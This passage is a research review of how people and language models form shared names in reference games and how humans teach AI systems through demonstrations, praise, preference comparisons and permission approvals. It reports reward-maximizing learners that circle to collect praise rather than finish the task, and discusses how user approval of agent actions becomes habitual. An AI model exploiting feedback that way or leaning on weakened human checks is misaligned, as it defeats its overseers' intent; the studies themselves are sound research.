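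On average, people chose words less closely related to their partner's last word when the partner was GPT-4o. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that players noticed how much the model adapted to their words and so adapted less themselves. What the researchers told players about their partner made no detectable difference. In Branigan's experiments, by contrast, people repeated a partner's words more when they simply believed it was a computer. But Cazalets and colleagues had only 20 players, so their study could easily have missed a modest effect of belief.

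### GPT-5 in the tangram game

Reference games show whether a description is understood, because the experimenter knows which picture the speaker meant. Copying alone doesn't show this. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), 109 students played a reference game online with either another student or GPT-5. Both partners saw the same ten tangrams. One described a marked figure in a single message, the other picked a figure, and both then saw the right answer. They swapped roles every turn for 50 turns, so each figure came up five times. The instructions referred only to a "partner", without specifying whether it was a person.

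| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Words at the start | Words at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 |

Pairs of people behaved like the students at Stanford forty years earlier. The two copies of GPT-5 ended up more accurate than the people but hardly shortened their wording. Mixed pairs improved at about the same pace as human pairs, but they started so low that they finished below where the human pairs had begun.

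Human pairs based 68% of their descriptions on what the figure resembled, as in "the ice skater". GPT-5 pairs did so in only 5% of theirs, and the rest mostly described triangles and their positions, with or without a comparison. In games that paired a person with GPT-5, the person often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt.

To test whether GPT-5's style was the problem, Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment in which some students had a GPT-5 partner with extra instructions. These told it to use comparisons, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. The researchers had adjusted the instructions in trial games between copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions looked human, starting with a phrase such as "leaping dancer" plus details and ending with the phrase alone.

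With these instructions, messages in mixed pairs were as short as those between people, and 59% of students thought GPT-5 was human, compared with 12% when it had the ordinary prompt. But accuracy rose only slightly and remained far below that of human pairs, and overlap in wording from one round to the next didn't rise significantly. Copies of GPT-5 playing each other with the same instructions were concise, consistent and accurate, so the model could evidently keep to short names when its partner was another copy.

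### Comparing partners with strangers

To compare real partners with players who had never met, Wang and colleagues cut up finished games and recombined them in three steps:

1. Take a round from one pair's game.
2. Find a round from a different pair's game with the same target, at a similar point in the game, with a similar number of turns and preferably the same outcome.
3. Put one pair's speaker together with the other pair's listener, and measure how much wording they share.

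Both members of such a *pseudo-pair* have encountered the figure before, but not with each other. Overlap in their wording should remain if it comes from the figure, the task or the speakers' general habits, but disappear if it comes from a shared history.

Among people, shared wording largely depended on partners actually talking to each other. The odds that a turn contained a shared label were about seven times higher in real pairs than in pseudo-pairs, which combine speakers from different conversations. Among pairs of GPT-5, an average of 97.9% of turns contained a shared label in real pairs and 98.2% in pseudo-pairs, so the high rate in real pairs is not evidence that the partners reached agreement with each other.

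Both percentages were so close to 100% that this measure had almost no room to show a difference. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words, compared with 7 for people, and two 59-word descriptions of the same shape are bound to share some words. The control therefore can't rule out that the models had formed pacts. Wang and colleagues did find a small advantage for real pairs of models on another measure, which counted how often shared labels recurred. The models also had few chances to develop a name, because a game ended as soon as one of them gave away the code that identified the target. They referred to each shape 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people.

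In Jones and colleagues' game, where every figure came up five times, the accuracy of GPT-5 pairs rose from 56% to 86% after one pass through the figures. The matcher probably learned which description belonged to which figure. When its partner repeated almost the same 56 words, it could find them in its context window and choose the same figure as last time, even if it had never seen how the description resembled the figure. That would be a kind of convention, since it depends on both sides keeping to a wording that could have been different. Changing partners halfway, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark did with people, would test this explanation. If it is right, accuracy should fall when GPT-5 gets a new partner whose context window contains different descriptions.

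### Matching baskets

Pairs of models do not improve in every experiment. *TRACE* (2026) describes work by Zhao and Conwell, who tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a tangram game. Human pairs had improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds of the game, but the pairs of models formed no comparable conventions.

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of models got worse. LVLMs are large vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. This experiment was closer to the original one at Stanford. A director described 12 baskets in order, a matcher had to reproduce the order, and both could type as much as they liked. They kept the same roles for four rounds. The 89 pairs covered every combination of people and GPT-5.2.

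Human pairs improved their accuracy from 80% to over 90% while using fewer words each round. Pairs of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77%. Accuracy declined most when GPT-5.2 directed a human matcher, starting at 85% and dropping by about 15 percentage points a round, while the model kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. Some human matchers asked the model clarifying questions but stopped when this didn't help. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lowest and did not improve, even though these pairs typed the most.

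Some of this decline had little to do with shared names. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which would ruin any pair's score. The researchers had also switched off its step-by-step reasoning so that it would reply at conversational speed. When they switched reasoning on in a few extra games between copies of the model, accuracy in the last round was 92% to 100%. They ran each setting only once or twice, so these figures are very rough, but they suggest that accuracy fell partly because GPT-5.2 lost track of the basket order.

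The two teams then worked together to find out why their results differed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran the basket game with pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of the newer GPT-5.5. Some pairs got general advice to be informative but concise, while others got instructions to keep track of their earlier descriptions and shorten them every round.

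With the general advice, GPT-5.2 used about 1,250 words a round and GPT-5.5 about 710, and these counts fell only modestly over five rounds. The direct orders cut them by 63% and 76%, respectively. GPT-5.5 then used labels such as "tall cylinder" and "bunny red eye" and repeated them exactly, and its accuracy was 97.5%. GPT-5.2 sometimes shortened a label so much that it fitted more than one basket, and its accuracy in the last round was 92.5%.

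So the models could shorten their descriptions when told to be brief, but didn't do so on their own. The prompts also differed in other respects, such as the required output format, so the instruction to be brief may not explain the whole difference. The short labels also arose differently from a human pair's. GPT-5.5's descriptions averaged about five words per basket in the first round, before the partners had any history to rely on. Opening with "bunny red eye" would be risky for a person talking to a stranger, but much less risky for a model talking to a copy of itself.

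Accuracy was high under both prompts and did not collapse as it had in the earlier basket experiment. The models could now see the pictures from previous rounds as well as the text, and the researchers had corrected their software. Either change could have helped, which is another reason not to read the earlier decline as a failure to build on shared history.

### Training models to shorten

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) tried to train language models to shorten their descriptions when they mention something again. They used software to search 2,000 television scripts for places where a character did this. Training then made the shorter phrase more likely at those points than a repeat of the original. A second set of examples made the longer phrase more likely at first mention, so that the model wouldn't use a short name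 before anyone could know what it meant.

The models played a word game in which they repeatedly described everyday objects, such as a dustpan, without naming them. The listener was always another model. Over six repetitions, the trained version of Google's Gemma shortened its descriptions by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and that of Meta's Llama by 14%. Both also became more accurate. The untrained models' descriptions often got longer. People shortened theirs to 17 characters, excluding the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because some thought the rules required it.

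Their other test was closer to an assistant's work. Each model had to complete an answer in a conversation about a public service, such as social security, using an official document. Trained Gemma referred back to things more concisely than untrained Gemma in 121 cases and less concisely in 45. Most of the remaining 315 cases were ties. But the test used only places where a human adviser had shortened a phrase, and the judge (GPT-4o) rated only concision, so a model that shortened phrases too often would also have scored well.

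Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a speaker model to favor short descriptions without giving it examples of people shortening theirs. The speaker played reference games with a listener model, using four pictures. At each turn the speaker produced four descriptions of the target picture, and the listener guessed the target from each one. Training made the shortest description that led to a correct guess more likely than any longer or unsuccessful one.

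This procedure doesn't compare a description with earlier ones in the same game, so descriptions presumably get shorter over time because of the listener. Early on, a two-word label tends to fail, so the shortest description that works is fairly long. Once the listener has seen a fuller description of the same picture, two words may be enough.

The trained speaker then played with new people. With photographs, its messages got 41% shorter during a game and listeners' success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages got 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition, listeners also responded 52% faster for photographs and 35% faster for tangrams.

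Both parts of the reward, success and brevity, mattered. A speaker trained only for success wrote messages that got 7% longer during a game, though it was more accurate than the speaker trained for both. When a speaker was trained only for brevity, its listener, another model, guessed at close to chance level. The first result fits Hawkins and colleagues' model of human speakers, in which a speaker who gives no weight to length never has a reason to prefer the short label.

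However, these listeners could only click on a picture. They couldn't question a description or suggest a better one, whereas in the Stanford tangram transcripts the matcher came up with some of the names that lasted. Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker learned to shorten its own names, which is much easier than agreeing on a name with someone else.

### Why mixed pairs do badly

People get tired of typing 56 words for the fifth time, while GPT-5 has no such reason to shorten its messages, which explains its long descriptions well. But this difference can't be the main reason people and GPT-5 misunderstood each other, because accuracy barely changed when the second experiment by Jones and colleagues made the messages as short as people's.

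Jones and colleagues lean towards another explanation, that partners need to see the figures in similar ways. If a person sees a dancer and GPT-5 sees a diamond on two triangles, they have little common basis for shared wording. GPT-5.2's difficulties with other companies' models also fit this explanation. In the few basket games that Zeng and colleagues ran with such pairs, accuracy in the last round ranged from 8% to 63%.

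The scores at the start of the tangram game are awkward for this explanation. If two copies of GPT-5 saw the figures alike and people saw them differently, the copies should have had a head start over mixed pairs. They began at 56%, and mixed pairs at 54%. The difference appeared only afterwards, when the copies learned quickly from feedback and the mixed pairs didn't. Nor can a difference in perception be insurmountable, since people understood Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker better and better. (For the tangrams, though, they had first trained its image processing on descriptions written by people, which may have removed just this obstacle.)

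The model may also adjust too little to what has worked. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people kept more of a description's wording if it had succeeded, and so did GPT-5 when its partner was another GPT-5. When GPT-5 described figures to a person, success made no significant difference. This would make the model's names hard to learn. But the humanlike instructions restored the effect of success and the gap remained, so this doesn't fully explain the gap either.

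The best explanation seems to be that people and models use the history of a game differently. A model can compare a long description word for word with one from 30 turns ago, while a person remembers a name like "the dancer" and forgets the triangles. Each method works when both partners use it. A person paired with GPT-5 gets descriptions that are hard to remember, and offers names that the model may not keep. However, the short descriptions in the second experiment should have been easier to remember, and they didn't help much. Perhaps people didn't readily see GPT-5's comparisons, which the researchers had tuned on other copies of GPT-5.

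A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could show GPT-5's short descriptions to people who hadn't played and ask them to pick the figures. If people did as well with these as with human directors' short descriptions, GPT-5's comparisons would be fine, and the problem would be how the partners used their history.

### From tangrams to everyday requests

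Experimenters choose tangrams and baskets because they have no obvious names. Most things that people discuss with an assistant do have names, and the material is often text that the model can read in full. Much of the difficulty in these games may come from interpreting pictures, which isn't needed for a task like shortening a paragraph. However, the players learned the right answer after every turn or at least every round, and assistants rarely get such clear feedback.

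The games are most relevant when a user refers to something that has no fixed name, using a short phrase like "the usual format" or "the version before we changed the ending", and relies on the model to work out the meaning from their shared history. Hua and colleagues note that models have come close to human performance as listeners in games with photographs, even when they were poor at shortening their own messages. This is encouraging because an assistant often has to interpret someone else's shorthand. GPT-5.2's poor performance as a matcher for people in the basket game is less encouraging.

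There is very little evidence on how names develop over weeks of real use. Massaro and Beccia's *Co-Adaptation in Human–Machine Interaction* summarises three analyses of one graduate student who used ChatGPT for seven weeks while learning academic writing in English. The student usually introduced the words that both came to use. The student also began to write more briefly and casually, while ChatGPT stayed formal.

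In the fifth week, ChatGPT's account of the "three moves" of a scientific introduction differed from the one taught in the student's course, and the student kept correcting it until the two matched. This is closer to what the tangram players did than copying pronouns is, because it involved working out what an expression referred to. But shared wording tended to fade between sessions, since ChatGPT kept nothing from one to the next.

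An assistant with memory could keep such a term, along with the correction that settled its meaning, but none of these experiments tested an assistant like that over several sessions. The newest model tested, GPT-5.5, played only with copies of itself, and the newest to play with people was GPT-5.2. Current models may well be better partners for people, but a high score with a copy of itself would not be enough to show that a model is.

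## How people adjust demonstrations and feedback to a learner

People also teach AI systems without describing what they want. They demonstrate a task, praise or correct what the system did, or choose the better of two results. They adjust all of these to the learner, much as the tangram directors adjusted their descriptions to the matcher. A system that doesn't account for this can learn the wrong thing from someone who is sincerely trying to help.

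### Doing a task and showing it

People who teach by demonstration choose their actions partly for what the learner will conclude from them. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking chicken. Someone making dinner does it as efficiently as they safely can, but when teaching a beginner, they might make sure the beginner sees them wash their hands thoroughly afterwards.

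The standard way for a machine to learn goals from demonstrations is *inverse reinforcement learning*. The program looks for the reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) that best explains what the person did. It usually assumes that the person was doing the task well, not teaching it.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people act differently when they teach. In their first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid to one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others for how well a partner did after watching them. People could reach one of the goals by going up and then right, or right and then up. Both routes were the same length, but going right first also looked like the start of a trip to a different goal. For the two goals where the choice of route mattered, people who were teaching took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with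 1.05 for those just doing the task.

In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Some colours were safe and others carried a two-point penalty, and the participants knew which. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. People who were teaching walked over several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth across them, apparently to show that they were safe. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people just doing the task. When the researchers gave both sets of routes to an inverse reinforcement learning program, it generally learned the rewards better from the teachers, even though it wasn't designed to expect teaching.

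The two groups won about the same number of points, because walking back and forth on safe tiles did not lose any. The experiment therefore shows that people will exaggerate when they lose no points by it, but not how much they would give up to do it.

#### An example with two goals

Ho and colleagues model teaching in two steps. A learner who thinks the person is just doing the task uses Bayes' rule to work out the goal *g* from the demonstration *d*:

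$$P_{\text{learn}}(g\mid d)=\frac{P_{\text{do}}(d\mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'}P_{\text{do}}(d\mid g')\,P(g')}$$

The teacher then favours demonstrations that would make this learner confident of the right goal:

$$P_{\text{show}}(d\mid g)\propto P_{\text{learn}}(g\mid d)^{\alpha}$$

The larger α is, the more strongly the teacher prefers the clearest demonstration.

Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals, A or B, and can take either a detour or the direct route. Someone who is just doing the task takes the detour with probability 0.3 if the goal is A and 0.05 if it is B. A learner should therefore assign A a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.05), or about 86%, after seeing the detour, but only 0.7/(0.7 + 0.95), or about 42%, after seeing the direct route. So the route that people usually take to A makes B look slightly more likely than A.

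When the person is teaching, with α equal to 2, the probability of the detour rises from 30% to 80% if the goal is A, but only from 5% to about 6% if the goal is B. The detour is no better a route to A than before, but it now gives the learner much stronger evidence of where the person is going.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) explained in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* why a person might sensibly accept a worse result now in order to teach. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them down by watching the human. The human therefore gains by teaching and the robot by learning, although the game has no explicit rule requiring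 either.

This is close to Lewis's signalling game with a shared reward, except that the human's actions also have effects of their own. An efficient route to A is therefore evidence about A even before the two players have agreed on anything.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

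Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, which are worth 1.00. A robot that assumes she is just doing the task infers that θ is below one half. The average over that range is 0.25, a strong preference for staples, so the robot makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her, so she gains 4.1 on the robot's turn after giving up 0.02 on her own.

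The same arithmetic gives the range of θ in which she does better by misleading the robot a little. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is always worth 51. One of each is therefore the better choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone just doing the task would choose it only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the system learn quickly, rather than the most efficient ones.

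They also simulated a robot learning to navigate, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to inform it than after efficient ones. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while an informative one also visited the second-best spot. The human could teach the robot best when it expected her to be fairly good but not perfect. If it assumed she acted at random, it learned nothing from her. If it assumed she was perfect, many reward functions predicted exactly the same route, so she had no way to show which was hers.

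Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) studied larger versions of the game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They found solutions in which the human teaches, the robot interprets her actions as teaching, and she gets more of what she wants. But a computer worked out both players' behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a real user to follow her half of the plan, and they leave open how two independent players would arrive at matching strategies, a problem the players in the signalling games also had.

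### When the learner expects a teacher

A robot that expects teaching can learn more from a teacher, but it can also misread someone who is only doing the task. In the example with two goals, such a robot becomes 93% confident of A after the detour, rather than 86%. After the direct route, it becomes 83% confident of B, because a teacher heading for A would probably have taken the detour. If the person was only doing the task, the robot should be only 58% confident of B.

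The table shows the learner's average error for each combination. The error is the square of the probability the learner assigns to the wrong goal, so lower is better.

| | Person just does the task | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Learner expects doing | 0.223 | 0.147 |
| Learner expects teaching | 0.276 | 0.108 |

A learner that expects a teacher and doesn't get one does worse than a learner that ignores the person and always says 50/50, which would have an error of 0.25. The opposite mistake does much less harm. A learner that doesn't expect teaching still benefits from it, because the teacher designed the demonstration for that kind of learner.

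Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that the ranking is the same in every game where both sides share a reward. Their proof has three steps:

1. With a teacher, the learner who expects teaching does at least as well as any other, because it is making the best possible use of what the teacher does.
2. With a learner who doesn't expect teaching, a teacher does at least as well as someone who just does the task, because teaching means improving on that behaviour for this learner.
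3. With someone who just does the task, the learner who expects exactly that does at least as well as any other.

Together, these results imply that the learner who wrongly expects to be taught performs worst. The proof assumes that the learner responds as well as possible to the person it imagines, and that the teacher never makes things worse by trying to teach. The second assumption may not hold for real people.

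Milli and Dragan therefore tried both kinds of learner on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' second experiment. As the theory predicts, expecting teaching from people who were just doing the task was worse than not expecting it from people who were trying to teach. But the learner that didn't expect teaching also did slightly better than the other learner with people who were trying to teach. This difference was not statistically significant, but the theory predicts the opposite, and the model of teaching had been tuned to data of this kind.

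Part of the reason seems to be that people teach inconsistently. The model of teaching fit only 70% of the teachers better than the model of doing did. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers with this mix, the accuracy of the learner that expected teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the other learner was hardly affected. The learner that expected teaching would still have been ahead at 90%, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

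A more accurate model of people didn't help the learner. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's actions better overall and still be worse at inferring their goals. It may be more accurate on actions that already make the goal obvious but less accurate on ambiguous ones, where accuracy matters more.

They suggest building simpler learners that people find easy to teach. This seems sensible as long as a system can't identify who is teaching it, although the evidence on real people comes from one small game with coloured tiles.

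### Praise that depends on what the learner usually does

Feedback raises a similar problem when it is policy-dependent, meaning that it depends on the learner's current *policy*, or rule for what to do in each situation. For example, "good" might mean only "better than last time". In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people give such feedback by having them train a virtual dog online to reach a goal without crossing some green cells.

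The dog followed a script. Its first two attempts were either bad (it walked through the green cells), all right (it avoided them but took a long way round) or good (it took the shortest safe route), and its third was always all right. Participants rated every step from −50, a mild electric shock, to 50, a treat. The average rating for the first step of the third attempt was 9.8 if the earlier attempts had been bad, −18.3 if they had been all right, and −10.8 if they had been good.

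People rewarded or punished the same step depending only on the dog's history. But improvement alone doesn't explain their feedback, because they also punished a dog that had been all right and stayed all right. They may have been impatient with a dog that wasn't learning.

#### COACH and TAMER

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity called the *advantage*:

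$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is how well things turn out if the learner takes action *a* in situation *s* and then carries on as usual, and $V(s)$ is how well they turn out if it simply does what it usually does. Suppose an assistant can write a poor summary worth 0, a decent one worth 5, or an excellent one worth 10. The feedback for each would then depend on what it usually writes:

| Usual summary | Feedback for a poor one | For a decent one | For an excellent one |
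|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Decent | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Excellent | −10 | −5 | 0 |

A user who is used to poor summaries praises a decent one, but a user who is used to excellent summaries complains about it. Users gradually stop praising excellent summaries once the assistant writes them every time.

The learning method COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses feedback directly to adjust the learner's habits. Positive feedback makes the recent action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves its likelihood unchanged. The learner therefore keeps an established habit when the trainer stops praising it.

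An earlier method, TAMER, treats each piece of feedback as a sample of a fixed score for that action in that situation. It learns to predict the score and picks the action with the highest prediction. Fading praise is a problem for any system that works like this. Suppose a user is satisfied with five excellent summaries but praises them less and less, rating them 10, 6 and 3 and then saying nothing about the last two. If the system counts silence as zero, the average is 3.8. A decent summary that once earned a 5 now has a higher score, so the system goes back to writing decent ones.

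MacGlashan and colleagues got a similar result with a real robot. They used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a pink ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession, and then to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was so much smaller than the earlier bursts that it lowered the predicted score for staying below the score for moving. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

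COACH learned all five behaviours the team tried on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the kinds of feedback COACH was designed for. People who don't know the method might give other kinds. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can fail to learn the best behaviour under three types of feedback, including advantage feedback, and proposed a variant that provably converges for all three.

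Trainers also differ in what they mean by silence. Because some trainers use it as a signal, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed learning methods that interpret feedback according to the trainer's strategy. Silence suggests a mistake if the trainer praises every success, and a success if the trainer only corrects mistakes. A system has to work out which strategy its trainer uses before it can learn from that trainer.

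### Rewards as messages

A learner can also treat reward as something to collect. Most reinforcement learning programs do this, looking for whatever behaviour earns the most reward over time. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) examines whether people's feedback suits such a learner.

In one study, 39 people rated a virtual dog's steps on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the far corner, without entering a garden. Rewarding each correct step, though it seems natural, can teach the dog not to reach the house. Suppose the dog goes up twice and right once, earning three rewards, then cuts down through the garden, where it gets two punishments, and earns another reward for leaving the garden and returning to the start. On average, people's ratings for these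 six steps added up to +1.20, on a scale where the highest rating for one step was +1. A dog that maximized its total reward would therefore keep repeating this loop and never go home.

Such a loop is called a *positive reward cycle*, and 36 of the 39 people created at least one. The researchers also asked people how they thought a dog would interpret various mixtures of scolding and praise, so that they could count only loops the participants should have expected a dog to enjoy. About as many people rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, as rewarded only the correct steps. When people rewarded any step onto the path, the dog could collect rewards by walking back and forth on it.

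In later experiments, people spent ten simulated days training programs that actually learned from the feedback. Some programs treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted, and others tried to maximize reward. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but they were much better at getting the first kind into the house. The reward-maximizing programs often circled to get more praise.

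The teachers could have fixed this by rewarding the dog only for reaching the house and punishing it for wrong turns, which worked for every program in simulations. But people did not cut rewards for intermediate steps more when the dog was exploiting them than when it wasn't. In two of the three experiments, some of the programs that were better at exploiting these rewards received slightly more of them.

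This is an important exception to the idea that users learn how a system interprets them and adjust. The participants were watching the dog and had been told that their bonus depended on how well it did, yet they kept treating it as if it understood praise. Ten short training days may not have been enough for them to work out what was wrong. People may also find it much easier to swap one word for another than to stop assuming that the learner is trying to understand them.

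### Training raters to fit the model

Developers of language models often avoid numerical ratings by asking people which of two results they prefer. This removes some of the ambiguity in praise, because the rater compares a result with the alternative on the screen and doesn't have to compare it with what the system did last week. The system still needs a rule that connects preferences to choices. The usual one gives each option a score *f* and assumes

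$$P(\text{choose 1 over 2})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(1)-f(2))}}$$

so that an option one point better wins 73% of the time. Training works backwards from the choices to the scores. If people choose by a different rule, the system will infer the wrong scores from perfectly sincere answers.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this with a driving game. The car loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal. For example, two clips of three moves each could both start six moves from the goal. In the first, the car picks up two coins but ends nine moves away. In the second, it drives straight towards the goal and ends three moves away.

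The most common model scores a clip by its *partial return*, the points earned during the clip. That is −1 for the first clip and −3 for the second, so the model predicts that people will choose the first 88% of the time. Another model uses *regret*, the amount by which the moves fell short of the best available. If there are no other coins, the first clip has a regret of 4 and the second has none, so this model predicts that people will choose the second 98% of the time. When someone does choose the second, a system that assumes partial return attributes the choice to the only difference it considers and infers that coins are bad.

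Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer so that the answers fit the system's existing model of how people choose, rather than looking for a better model. They first taught everyone how the game awarded points, which let them check the answers against known rewards.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Answers moved towards partial return? | Answers moved towards regret? |
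|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught it in one game, then asked about another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

Developers can't display the figures in practice, because if they already knew the true rewards, they wouldn't need to ask. Rewording the question is the easiest method to adopt. The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either immediate outcomes or good decision-making. In a version of the game with an element of chance, another new wording moved answers towards a model it wasn't meant to favour. The groups were also small, and the tests compared individual answers even though each person gave dozens, so the p-values probably make the results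 look firmer than they are.

An obvious objection is that this trains people to suit the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They add that no model will ever describe people perfectly, so it makes sense to help people match the model as well as to improve the model.

Their own survey partly supports the objection. In the experiment with two games, they told each group that the better path was always the one that scored higher on the measure the group had just learned, and asked how often people agreed. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 6.6 for people who had learned regret and 4.8 for those who had learned partial return. But it was the second group whose answers changed, apparently because partial return is easier to calculate. People can evidently learn to give answers that fit a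 rule they only partly accept.

A better fit didn't always help the system either. After people had learned to use partial return in the original game, their answers matched the model more closely, but the system learned comparatively poor rewards from them. In most of the other experiments, it learned better ones. The researchers could see the difference only because they had set the rewards themselves. A developer working with real preferences, such as preferences about the tone of an email, could see that people's answers fit the model better but couldn't directly check whether those answers still expressed what people wanted.

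The method matters less for ordinary chat models because they usually learn from comparisons of single replies, where these models of how people choose largely coincide. It would matter more for agents that work through many steps. Raters may already be adapting without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues, which found that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will shape a learning system. Those raters are teaching, like the people who walked back and forth over safe tiles, while the system treats their answers as plain reports of what they prefer.

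### What an approval means

People give AI agents another kind of feedback when they approve an action, interrupt it or let it run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of these controls changes with experience.

New users let the agent approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to Blockchain News's summary of the study. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

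Interruptions rose by only four percentage points, which the news site The Decoder considered small. Experienced users may also interrupt the agent more because they give it harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Anthropic notes that the rise in automatic approval may partly reflect people changing the default setting to suit their preferences as they learn what the agent can do. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, as Hicke and Tomlinson found when they compared newer and older Copilot users.

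Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users who keep the permission prompts accept 97% of requests, and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic used the figure to argue for a mode that asks much less often, so it had a reason to present manual approval as weak. It also acknowledges that most of the requests were probably safe and routine.

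Careful and careless users can both approve 97% of an agent's proposed actions. Suppose a user would want 97% of the actions, and she reads each request and accepts exactly those. Her approval then means that she wanted the action. Now suppose a tired user would want only 90% of the actions, and she accepts 99% of those and 79% of the rest. She also approves 97% overall (0.891 + 0.079), but the chance that she would want an action she approved is 0.891/0.97, or 92%, barely more than the 90% before she clicked. To tell these users apart, researchers would need to know what they wanted independently of what they clicked. They could, for example, occasionally propose a harmless action that the user has already ruled out, and see whether she accepts it.

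Refusals are more informative. A refusal from the tired user raises the chance that the action was unwanted from 10% to 70%. An interruption from an experienced user may be similarly informative, since she chose to let the agent run and then found a reason to stop it. But the interruption doesn't show what that reason was. She might have seen a mistake, remembered something she forgot to mention, or changed her mind.

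A user who turns on automatic approval decides once about the agent in general and doesn't judge most of its actions individually. If she says nothing, she may be watching and satisfied, or she may not be watching. A new user who clicks "approve" and an experienced user who says nothing may think equally well of the same action, just as a trainer may value a habit as much after she stops praising it. A developer who gives each click a fixed positive score and silence a zero would conclude that the agent does better work for beginners, even if both groups are equally satisfied.

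## Systems retrained on their users' adapted language

When a developer retrains a system on users' approvals, complaints and reworded requests, the wordings that some people found by trial and error help determine how the system interprets everyone else's requests. Amazon retrained Alexa this way on a very large scale, and its engineers later described how the process could undo its own improvements.

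### Learning from what customers said next

A customer's second attempt at a request can serve as a correction of the first, as in the "stickable me" example. In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2020) describe the software that collected these corrections. It had been running for more than nine months when they wrote the paper.

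The software used a table of replacements to correct requests after Alexa's speech recognition and before its language understanding, without changing either. If the speech recogniser produced "play maj and dragons", the software passed on "play imagine dragons" instead. Alexa didn't ask the customer to confirm, because the engineers thought constant questions would be another annoyance.

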